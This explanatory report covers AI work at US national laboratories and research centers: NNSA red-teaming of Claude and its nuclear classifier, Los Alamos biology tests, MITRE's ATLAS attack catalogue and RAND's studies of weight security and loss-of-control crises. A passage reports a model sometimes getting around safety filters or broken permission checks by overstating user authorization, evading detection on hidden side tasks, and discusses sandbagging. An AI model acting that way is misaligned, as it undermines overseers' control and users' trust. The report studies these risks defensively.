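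The Los Alamos officials who spoke to Vox in January 2026 didn't seem worried about AI getting out of control. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, could not recall discussing with colleagues how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. Bob Webster, deputy director of weapons, dismissed the idea that the laboratory was building anything like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. These few officials, speaking to a reporter, may not represent the other 18,000 or so employees. Their attitude would still help explain why the agreement doesn't include alignment research.

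### The agreements by late 2026

Venado is still central to Los Alamos National Laboratory's plans. The laboratory's August 2026 fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, puts Venado first among its strengths in AI. By then o3 was more than a year old, which is a long time for a frontier model. Online customers can usually switch to a newer model as soon as the company releases it, but on a closed network someone has to bring in the new weights and get them approved.

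The scientists who lost access to Venado will have to wait for a full replacement. Los Alamos is getting two more machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) gave 2027 and 2028 as the dates for full deployment. Only a first test server was due that summer, when Vox had expected both machines.

The August fact sheet also lists evaluating "AI's reliability, safety, and security" among what the laboratory could do with sustained investment. Work on reliability could include alignment research, but so far it is only one line in a request for support.

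Anthropic's arrangements came into doubt on February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. FedScoop reported that the order included a six-month phase-out. Claude was then available at Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of Anthropic products.

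The Genesis Mission kept growing in July 2026, when the Department of Energy announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, some of it as access to AI models and computing time instead of cash (Department of Energy, 2026). A consortium now includes all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. The department also chose the mission's first projects, and Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 of them (Horwath, 2026).

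### Could the partnerships help spies?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published Jacob Wentz's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, which argues that each new company or cloud service with access to laboratory data gives attackers another way in. They don't need to break into a weapons laboratory if a partner with weaker security has the same data. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has already used stolen software credentials and compromised cloud accounts to take sensitive data from other targets.

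Wentz also worries about what could happen if foreign hackers tried to steal an unreleased model that a company kept on systems close to a nuclear laboratory's. The hackers might also pick up nuclear information. Even if they didn't, US officials could mistake the theft for spying on the nuclear arsenal and retaliate far more strongly than they would over commercial secrets. Wentz sees one benefit, which is that the risk of a strong response might deter some thieves.

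Classified weapons systems are on isolated networks, so the first argument is weaker for the most sensitive material. Wentz accepts this but points out that isolated networks can still be attacked. An insider could copy files, for instance. But Venado is an unattractive target for a thief who only wants o3, because OpenAI has the same weights on its own systems, and Wentz notes that the company has reported breaches there.

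Isolation also does not protect against faults already in the model when it arrives. If someone tampered with the weights before delivery, the guards and locked briefcases would not stop the tampered version from reaching the classified network. The laboratory would have to find the problem by testing the model.

The argument about new ways into laboratory systems is stronger for unclassified work, which includes a lot of valuable research. Livermore's staff probably used Claude on an unclassified network, and the Genesis Mission is meant to connect laboratories, companies and cloud services. Wentz's reasoning about the American Science Cloud, a proposed service for sharing scientific data, also applies to the Genesis platform.

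The danger of misunderstanding is harder to judge. A laboratory could often tell which network the intruders had entered, but it might not know what they were looking for. Wentz gives no example of officials mistaking commercial theft for nuclear espionage. A break-in at a nuclear laboratory would alarm officials whether or not the laboratory had an AI partner. A partnership adds to the danger mainly if it gives commercial thieves a new reason to break in, such as a company's secret model weights on the laboratory's unclassified network. None of the 2025 announcements describes storing weights that way, but the model-sharing agreements planned for Genesis could lead to it.

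Wentz recommends strict approval and identity checks for anyone who joins the Science Cloud, and says the most sensitive data should stay inside the laboratories. He also wants the government to designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more federal help against foreign hackers.

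## How is a frontier model tested inside a classified program?

The fullest public account of such a test comes from Anthropic, which began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in 2024 to test whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The results are secret, but Anthropic has described how the two organizations divided the work, what they could tell each other, and how the testing led to a filter for nuclear misuse in Claude's conversations.

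### Red-teaming in a Top Secret environment

An AI company can test only part of the risk that its model helps someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. When OpenAI tested its o1 model for this risk, it used no classified information or Restricted Data. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop such a weapon, but the company could not fully assess some of the steps involved. It wrote that a comprehensive test would need the Department of Energy.

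Anthropic relied on the government for nuclear testing and ran none of its own, according to its safety report on Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. The report dates Anthropic's formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024. Red-teaming began that April, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June. Anthropic made the project public in November 2024, when the pilot had about three months left.

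The NNSA tested Claude in a Top Secret environment rather than through Anthropic's website, because the testers' questions might give away secrets. A weapons designer's question can reveal which problems the designer considers important, even if the model's answer is useless. Anthropic therefore worked with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before.

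### What each side could tell the other

Anthropic does not publish the results and does not see most of them. According to the Opus 4 report, the NNSA gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance". That may be enough to decide whether to release a model, but it is much less useful for fixing one, since an engineer would normally start by reading the conversations in which the model failed.

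Anthropic also had confidential information, and could not give the NNSA its users' real conversations as examples of what people ask about nuclear subjects. In its August 2025 account, Anthropic called bridging this gap between a security agency and a private company the most challenging part of the project, harder than the technical work.

Their solution was to exchange a list of warning signs and a set of invented conversations:

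1. The NNSA used what it had learned from a year of red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators. These help to separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. It works like an email spam filter, but it looks for dangerous nuclear conversations instead of junk mail.
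3. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
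5. Anthropic refined the classifier using the NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

The NNSA could do all this without explaining why an indicator was on the list. Someone who could try thousands of questions on the classifier might still learn something about which subjects the NNSA considers sensitive, so the agency presumably chose indicators it was willing to reveal. Anthropic also credits the Energy Department's national laboratories as co-developers, without naming them.

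By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing even less about nuclear risk. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, has long sections on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company still assesses nuclear threats. The administration's break with Anthropic in February 2026 may have affected the NNSA's role in this assessment.

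### What the accuracy figures imply

Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025. In preliminary tests on the synthetic prompts, it flagged 94.8% of the concerning ones and none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It mislabeled the other 5.2% of concerning prompts as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported these as benign conversations labeled harmful, and later corrected the error.

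These three figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts in the test. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then:

accuracy = *p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × correct-clearance rate

0.962 = 0.948*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.052*p*

*p* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the test prompts were therefore concerning, or between 71% and 75% allowing for rounding in the published figures. In a set of 300, that would be about 219 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the 219.

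Almost every conversation on a public chatbot is harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right nearly all the time. Overall accuracy therefore means little there, and the detection rate and the false-alarm rate matter separately.

The classifier raised no false alarms, but this is limited evidence because the test included only about 81 benign prompts. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of *f* has a (1 − *f*)^81 chance of a perfect score on 81 benign prompts, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.6%. The test therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above about 3.6% at the 95% confidence level.

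A rate of 3.6% would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, people have 100,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects, and 10 are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten of those attempts. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

| True false-alarm rate | Chance of a perfect score on 81 benign prompts | False alarms | Share of flags that are real attempts |
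|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 5% | 3,600 | 1 in 380 |
| 1% | 44% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

A classifier from any of the last three rows could easily have scored perfectly in Anthropic's test, but the three would create very different amounts of work for reviewers. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to run about 3,000 benign prompts without a single false alarm. A language model can write that many at little expense, but having NNSA experts check them would cost much more.

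This assumes that the synthetic prompts resemble real conversations and that the final score came from prompts the developers had not used to improve the classifier. If they reused the same prompts across cycles, the published figures would overstate the classifier's performance.

The 5.2% miss rate is also uncertain, since about 11 misses in 219 prompts would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 9%. How much the misses matter depends on whether the classifier is meant to find dangerous users or to keep information from them. Someone who makes ten attempts would almost certainly be flagged at least once. But if each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did.

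### The classifier on live traffic

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already running it on some of Claude's traffic as an experimental safeguard. The classifier soon produced false alarms: when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events.

Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that the users were discussing the news. A second stage like this can make a high false-alarm rate tolerable. If it cleared 99 of every 100 false alarms, the 3,600 in the worst row of the table would fall to 36, though it might also clear some real attempts by mistake.

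The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one way, since nobody had written these prompts with the classifier in mind. But a red-teamer's prompts may be easier to recognize than the questions of a careful spy, who could spread a project over many innocent-looking conversations.

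Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well on real traffic but did not report a detection rate. Such a rate would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations went unnoticed. The company planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, so that other companies could build similar filters with the NNSA.

### Does Claude have dangerous nuclear knowledge?

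Heidy Khlaaf doubts that the classifier protects anything. She has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes AI companies. According to the institute, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

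Anthropic had explained in its announcement, before this criticism, that it built the classifier because the physics behind nuclear reactors also applies to weapons, and it wanted to watch for dangerous technical knowledge as its models became more capable. This argument is partly about future models, so it could be right even if Khlaaf was right about the Claude of 2025.

Khlaaf's premise that Claude wasn't trained on classified documents is plausible, since nobody has reported otherwise. But a model could be dangerous without having seen any. It might combine public facts that are harmless separately, explain them to someone who couldn't have understood them alone, or correct that person's mistakes. Classification reviewers at the laboratories also worry that harmless details could become dangerous when combined.

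There are other reasons to think the danger is small. A bomb needs nuclear material, which governments control and a chatbot cannot supply. OpenAI's finding that o1 could not meaningfully help fits Khlaaf's view, although OpenAI tested the model without secret data.

The best evidence would be the NNSA's own results. If its experts spent a year trying and got nothing useful, Khlaaf was right about the models they tested. The classifier's existence doesn't prove her wrong, because the NNSA might have wanted one as a precaution. Even if she was right, the classifier could identify people trying to build a weapon, and the authorities would want to know about them however bad Claude's advice was.

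### Los Alamos's biology tests with OpenAI

Los Alamos's work with OpenAI on biological risks has been much more open. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced that the two would test whether GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, could help people carry out biological experiments. In earlier tests, GPT-4 had given "a mild uplift" in finding information that could contribute to a biological threat, but those tests involved only written tasks.

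Describing a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out, so OpenAI and Los Alamos planned to give experts and novices harmless tasks, such as growing cells or inserting foreign genes into bacteria, as stand-ins for more dangerous work. OpenAI (2024) was especially interested in GPT-4o's ability to see and speak, because a novice could point a camera at the equipment and ask what to do next without having to describe it. A new Los Alamos group that studies AI risks would lead the laboratory's side of the work.

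The study Los Alamos eventually published was smaller and used a different model. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of bench work. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Over about three days, each had to insert a gene for proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, into *E. coli* and get the bacteria to produce the protein.

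Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when participants had to grow the altered bacteria and switch on the gene. The o1 group may have done better because the model helped or because of luck. If o1 had no effect, random assignment alone would put at least three of the four successes in the o1 group about 26% of the time.

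Participants then got a second attempt, which brought the o1 group's total to four. For the other group, the paper reports one additional success, which should make two out of five, but gives the total as three.

The researchers dropped the voice and video version of ChatGPT after early trials. Volunteers found it distracting, and it often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but o1's answers were so long that they slowed people down.

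Romero-Severson and colleagues called their work a pilot and said the task may have been too easy to reveal much difference. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a report on a later randomized trial, describes earlier hands-on studies as rare and either very small or short. The Los Alamos team concluded that future studies should focus on how AI helps people rather than on statistical significance. That would help developers decide where to put safeguards, but a company deciding whether to release a model would still want to know how large the effect is.

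Because Los Alamos published the study, anyone can notice the error in its totals or argue with its choice of task. Only someone with a clearance and a reason to see the NNSA's nuclear results could correct a similar mistake in them.

### Who is responsible for nuclear testing?

In October 2024, six months after the red-teaming of Claude began, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that made testing AI models for nuclear risks a formal government duty. The Department of Energy would lead this work, mainly through the NNSA. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would lead voluntary unclassified testing for most other dangers, including biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks.

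The memorandum (White House, 2024) called for the NNSA to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data. These facilities would have automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and technical and legal arrangements for bringing in companies' models quickly. Testers would evaluate each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more capable. Such training can stop a model from refusing requests, and refusals make it hard to tell what information the model could provide.

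The department had 180 days to complete its first evaluation and had to finish within 30 days of getting the model. It also had to report to the president every year on its findings, any corrective action needed, and whether its testing methods were good enough. The 30-day limit was ambitious for an agency that spent about a year red-teaming Claude. The NNSA still described limited AI infrastructure as an obstacle to rapid testing in its proposal to the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology, according to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*.

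President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum on June 5, 2026, and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had imposed "ideological mandates" and left the military too dependent on single suppliers.

The public text of the new memorandum does not assign nuclear testing to anyone. It directs several agencies, including the Department of Energy, to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists joint red-teaming as one possible activity. It also orders a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain a nuclear testing duty. The NNSA may be able to continue testing without such a duty, since it was already testing Claude before the 2024 memorandum. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a web page that predates the new memorandum, describes the department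 as the government's lead for nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models.

Both memoranda also touch on alignment research. The 2024 version directed the Department of Energy and other agencies to prioritize AI safety research, which could include interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The 2026 version calls for research on "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. This definition is close to that of alignment. Neither memorandum makes alignment research part of the nuclear tests.

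The laboratories can also work on testing through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 to carry out the first memorandum. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories, one of which was Pacific Northwest (PNNL, 2024). Members share expertise and equipment, develop new tests and red-team jointly. By May 2026, a month before the first memorandum lapsed, CAISI led the task force, which had participants from more than ten agencies.

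On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, that also gives the agency a better place to run AI on secret data. The service can handle Restricted Data classified up to Secret, the level below Top Secret. It is the first cloud approved to process such data across the whole organization, and it connects the agency's laboratories, factories and other sites. The listed purposes are weapons development, simulation, data analysis and work for the Genesis Mission. They do not include safety testing, but the service would suit it well because cleared staff at several laboratories can use the same model and the same secret data.

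### What a nuclear test can reveal about a model

A red team that gets dangerous help from a model has shown that the model can provide it. Failing to get such help is weaker evidence that the model can't, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions, or the model may have refused to give information it had or performed below its real ability.

A model can refuse or underperform on test tasks even after developers remove its safeguards. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos 5.1 in some of its biological weapons tests, and it still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic did not think this significantly affected its conclusions. A model that deliberately did this to seem less dangerous than it was would be "sandbagging". The results of a security test therefore depend partly on whether the model performs as well as it can, which the test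 itself may not measure.

Anthropic looks for sandbagging in a separate alignment assessment. For Mythos 5.1, it monitored the model's everyday work inside the company, searched training records for cheating, and examined the model's internal workings. The monitoring found no sandbagging. Anthropic did find rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The model was also unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which Anthropic saw as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

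Anthropic needed no nuclear secrets for any of this. Public accounts suggest that the NNSA's red-teamers tested only whether a malicious user could get help from the model. A model that refused every such request could still invent the result of a failed weapons simulation, or exceed its permissions when it appeared to be unmonitored. The classifier would not help either, because it checks for signs of a user's intent, not for signs that the model is deceiving the user.

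The NNSA has experts who could recognize a false answer about a weapon when almost anyone else would be fooled. They could use that knowledge to test a model's honesty on realistic classified work, both when the model is being watched and when it is not. No public account describes the NNSA doing this.

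## What do MITRE, RAND and similar centers contribute?

The NNSA keeps its nuclear test results secret, but MITRE and RAND have published detailed work on AI safety. Most of it concerns people who might trick an AI system, steal its weights or use it to develop a weapon. RAND has also studied how governments should respond if an AI system escapes human control. Both organizations run FFRDCs, but much of this work was done elsewhere in the organizations, including at RAND centers funded partly by donations.

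### MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems

In October 2020 MITRE started ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of ways to attack AI. MITRE modeled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how hackers break into computer networks.

In the July edition, MITRE (2026) sorts the attacks under 16 tactics, the goals an attacker might have at each stage, such as learning about a target or stealing data. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two, which are specific to AI, are getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a substitute model to practice on.

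Under the tactics are techniques, the particular methods an attacker could use. The table shows the main parts of one entry.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and name | AML.T0002, Acquire Public AI Artifacts |
| Description | The attacker collects public models, data or software like those the target uses |
| Systems affected | Predictive, generative and agentic AI |
| Maturity | Realized |
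| Narrower versions | Datasets, models |

The maturity rating shows how strong the evidence for a technique is. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work in an academic setting, "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. A narrower version of a technique can have a different rating from the broader one. For instance, collecting public datasets is rated only "Demonstrated".

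A bank testing its customer-service chatbot could start by trying each of the Realized techniques for generative AI, then look up countermeasures in ATLAS for those that worked. Techniques rated Feasible could wait unless the bank expected unusually skilled attackers.

Companies supply much of the new material in ATLAS. Since 2024, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has run a project in which member companies help expand it. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thanked 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, and credited the project with more than 45 new techniques and 20 new case studies. ATLAS now has monthly releases, partly because attacks on AI agents are developing quickly.

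The project also wrote code that lets defenders run attacks from the catalogue as security tests. In the first scenarios, an attacker used prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, slipping instructions into text that the model reads. Users can run the same attack on different models.

In 2025 MITRE's ATLAS had 112 techniques, including sub-techniques, and 33 case studies. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, now counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies. MITRE also has more contributors and broader criteria for what to include, so attacks have not necessarily increased at the same rate.

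ATLAS's main limitation for alignment research is that it describes what an "adversary" does. Suppose an AI agent gives itself extra permissions to finish a job for its user. ATLAS's Privilege Escalation tactic describes almost the same behavior, but the agent's action wouldn't fit unless an attacker had caused it. Alignment researchers could still borrow the format for a catalogue of model misbehavior, which would be more useful if each entry stated whether the behavior had appeared only in an artificial experiment, in a realistic test, or in ordinary use.

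### MITRE's assurance work and advice to the White House

MITRE's work on AI assurance comes closer to alignment. It defines assurance as an engineering process for finding, assessing and managing the risks of an AI system throughout the system's life. On May 29, 2025, MITRE (2025) urged the White House science office to fund more research on it, and set out four steps. The example here, an AI agent that sorts applications for disability benefits, is invented:

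1. Find out what needs assurance. The agency works out what the agent has to do and who could suffer if it fails. It decides that the agent must never reject anyone because of a missing document.
2. Rank the risks by likelihood and by the damage they could do. Inventing a medical record ranks above answering slowly.
3. Evaluate the system. Testers give the agent incomplete files and check whether it reports the gaps. They also try to trick it with hostile instructions in an application.
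4. Manage the risks. The agency has staff review every rejection, and keeps monitoring the agent after it goes into service.

The incomplete files are a limited form of alignment research, like the missing-file test, and the hostile instructions are a security test.

MITRE also proposed a network of assurance laboratories for different sectors, with secure data and realistic simulations. These would work with "Federal Frontier Labs", its most ambitious proposal, in which government, AI companies and universities would adapt commercial models and train specialized ones on federal data. The frontier labs would cover open science, defense and intelligence. MITRE thought the government could install large, ready-made computing units, some for classified research, within 12 months of authorization.

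MITRE suggested a new type of vetting, similar to a security clearance, for researchers who are neither government employees nor contractors. This could ease the shortage of cleared AI specialists, although MITRE did not say whether foreign researchers would qualify. MITRE also called for test environments that would give early warning of advances in AI, including in its ability to act autonomously.

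MITRE recommended seven "Grand Challenges" for federal AI research, including drug discovery, chip design, energy and cybersecurity. None is about alignment, and MITRE treated assurance as useful for all of them. It also suggested that national laboratories and FFRDCs could bring partners together, which would mean more work for MITRE.

Like the Federal Frontier Labs, the Genesis Mission, which began six months later, combines federal data, company models and government computers. But the order that started it includes no equivalent of the assurance laboratories.

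### RAND's security levels for model weights

RAND's most influential contribution may be a scale for how well a company protects its model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, each based on the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
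| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Restricted software for all work with the weights, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight layers |

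RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security. They identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, they rated the feasibility of each attack from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for five classes of attacker. Each security level includes protection against the attacks that scored above 1 for the matching class. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for state hackers, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

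The two highest levels are more informed guesses than measurements. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Secrecy made the question harder to settle. RAND included a few advanced methods because several experts testified that states had used them, though the evidence was not public.

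RAND concluded that SL5 was not possible in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security community. A laboratory like Los Alamos already has some of what SL5 requires, including isolated networks and guards. But RAND also lists extra, less secure copies of the weights as a way for attackers to steal them, so a laboratory's security offers limited protection when the developer keeps its own copy.

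These levels could make alignment research harder. From SL3 upward, people can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND argues that most uses of a model don't require free access to its full weights. That is true of answering customers' questions, but researchers who study a model's internal workings often need such access, or at least special tools that provide part of it. Some of the experts also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. A company that followed this advice would have to decide how many of those places to give to alignment researchers.

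### Protecting ideas as well as weights

In July 2026 RAND extended the scale to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) noted that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who stole the ideas could save years of work without taking any weights.

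Ideas are harder to protect because they are in people's heads, emails and code, and a researcher can give one away in a conversation. The study identifies 44 ways ideas could leak and defines five security levels for them, in addition to those for weights. An organization could choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas. The main protection is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information they need. At the upper levels, protection could involve government-style vetting, shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel.

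A new way to train models to be honest could count as one of these insights, because RAND's definition includes any technique that improves a desirable feature of an AI system. A company might then keep the method from outside researchers, or even from most of its own staff, so fewer people could check whether it worked.

Other researchers have adopted RAND's terminology. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* starts from RAND's highest security level and sets requirements for AI data centers. It aims to protect them without slowing researchers more than necessary, and is designed for regular updates. RAND offered its own lists only as a starting point for security teams, so a standard that a company could build to is a considerable step forward.

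### What if an AI system escapes control?

RAND has studied how to prepare for the kind of failure that alignment research tries to prevent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) considered cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. It found that governments had no shared way to recognize such an incident and AI companies had no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Detection depended mostly on the companies' own tests, even though a model might behave differently when tested.

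Somani and colleagues recommended that governments agree on a definition and on warning signs, consider requiring companies to report incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. They also recommended that companies rehearse their emergency procedures and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. They doubted that firewalls and malware detection would be enough, particularly if the AI had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

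Three months later RAND published the results of a crisis exercise on the same theme. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, each designed for 10 to 16 people playing senior US national security officials. In the first round, they had to advise the president on a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

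The participants' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed. A response suited to an attack by China could be wrong if a rogue AI was responsible, so they badly wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also wanted more resilient infrastructure, with backup systems and secure communications, and a response plan written in advance. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

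Four sessions of role-play can't show how likely such an attack is, and the designers decided how far the agents had spread. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack in responding to one. One gap was in the ability to analyze an unfamiliar AI model within days, and participants noted that most people with this skill work for private companies. Alignment researchers could help fill that gap, since they already study why models misbehave.

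A European follow-up dealt with criminals instead of rogue AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The officials could not assess the first model independently and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. RAND worked on these exercises with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

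### An experiment on AI and biological tools

RAND's views on biological risk have changed as the models have changed. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, compared attack plans that red teams wrote with and without language models, and concluded that the models of that time did not measurably change the risk. A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion, based on conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Those conversations showed that the models could provide the information, but the earlier study tested whether having a model improved a team's plan, which is harder to show.

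In the latest work, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues tested whether AI agents could operate specialist biology software that most people would struggle to use. The agents were built on seven frontier models, some closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private, and others open for anyone to download.

The first part tested whether the agents, which could search the web, could choose the right tool. It had 32 questions about what tools do in general and 29 about a particular design goal that involved some risk. The researchers asked each question in multiple-choice and open-ended forms, running each form three times on each of seven models, for 2,562 attempts in total. Many models scored about 80% on the general questions, far better than guessing from a list of 53 tools. All seven did worse on the design questions,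 partly because the closed models often refused to answer or ran into safety filters. But models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. The two sets asked about different things, so the added context may not be the only reason for the drop.

In the second part, agents had to run two tools, one that predicts how viruses might evade immunity and one that designs proteins. For the first, the researchers removed the published results from the files and asked the agents to reproduce them. For the second, the agents had to redesign a known protein while keeping its essential parts. The agents sometimes completed both tasks, but most agents were unreliable, and many failures came from mishandling data. Giving them more biological information did not consistently help.

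This security testing took place entirely on computers. Nobody made the proteins or checked whether they would work, so the experiment shows only that agents can complete some early steps that used to require a specialist. Los Alamos's experiment with novices in a real laboratory tested a later step, but it had far fewer participants than RAND's experiment had questions.

As in nuclear testing, the refusals also leave it unclear what the closed models could have done without their safeguards.

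### Who did the work?

None of these publications openly relied on classified documents. The table shows where each came from and which of the three kinds of AI work it belongs to.

| Work | Part of the organization | Kind of AI work |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE, with additions from its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which is not an FFRDC | Support for security testing |
| AI assurance | MITRE, which published the advice under its own name | Security testing and limited alignment research |
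| Security levels for weights | RAND's Meselson Center, not an FFRDC | None of the three, since it protects models without testing them |
| Security levels for ideas | RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, not an FFRDC | None of the three |
| US crisis exercises | RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, not an FFRDC | None of the three, since it tests officials' plans |
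| Biological tools experiment | RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, not an FFRDC | Security testing |

RAND's European crisis exercises and its study of loss of control also fall outside the three categories. They prepare governments for a failure of alignment or security and do not involve examining a model.

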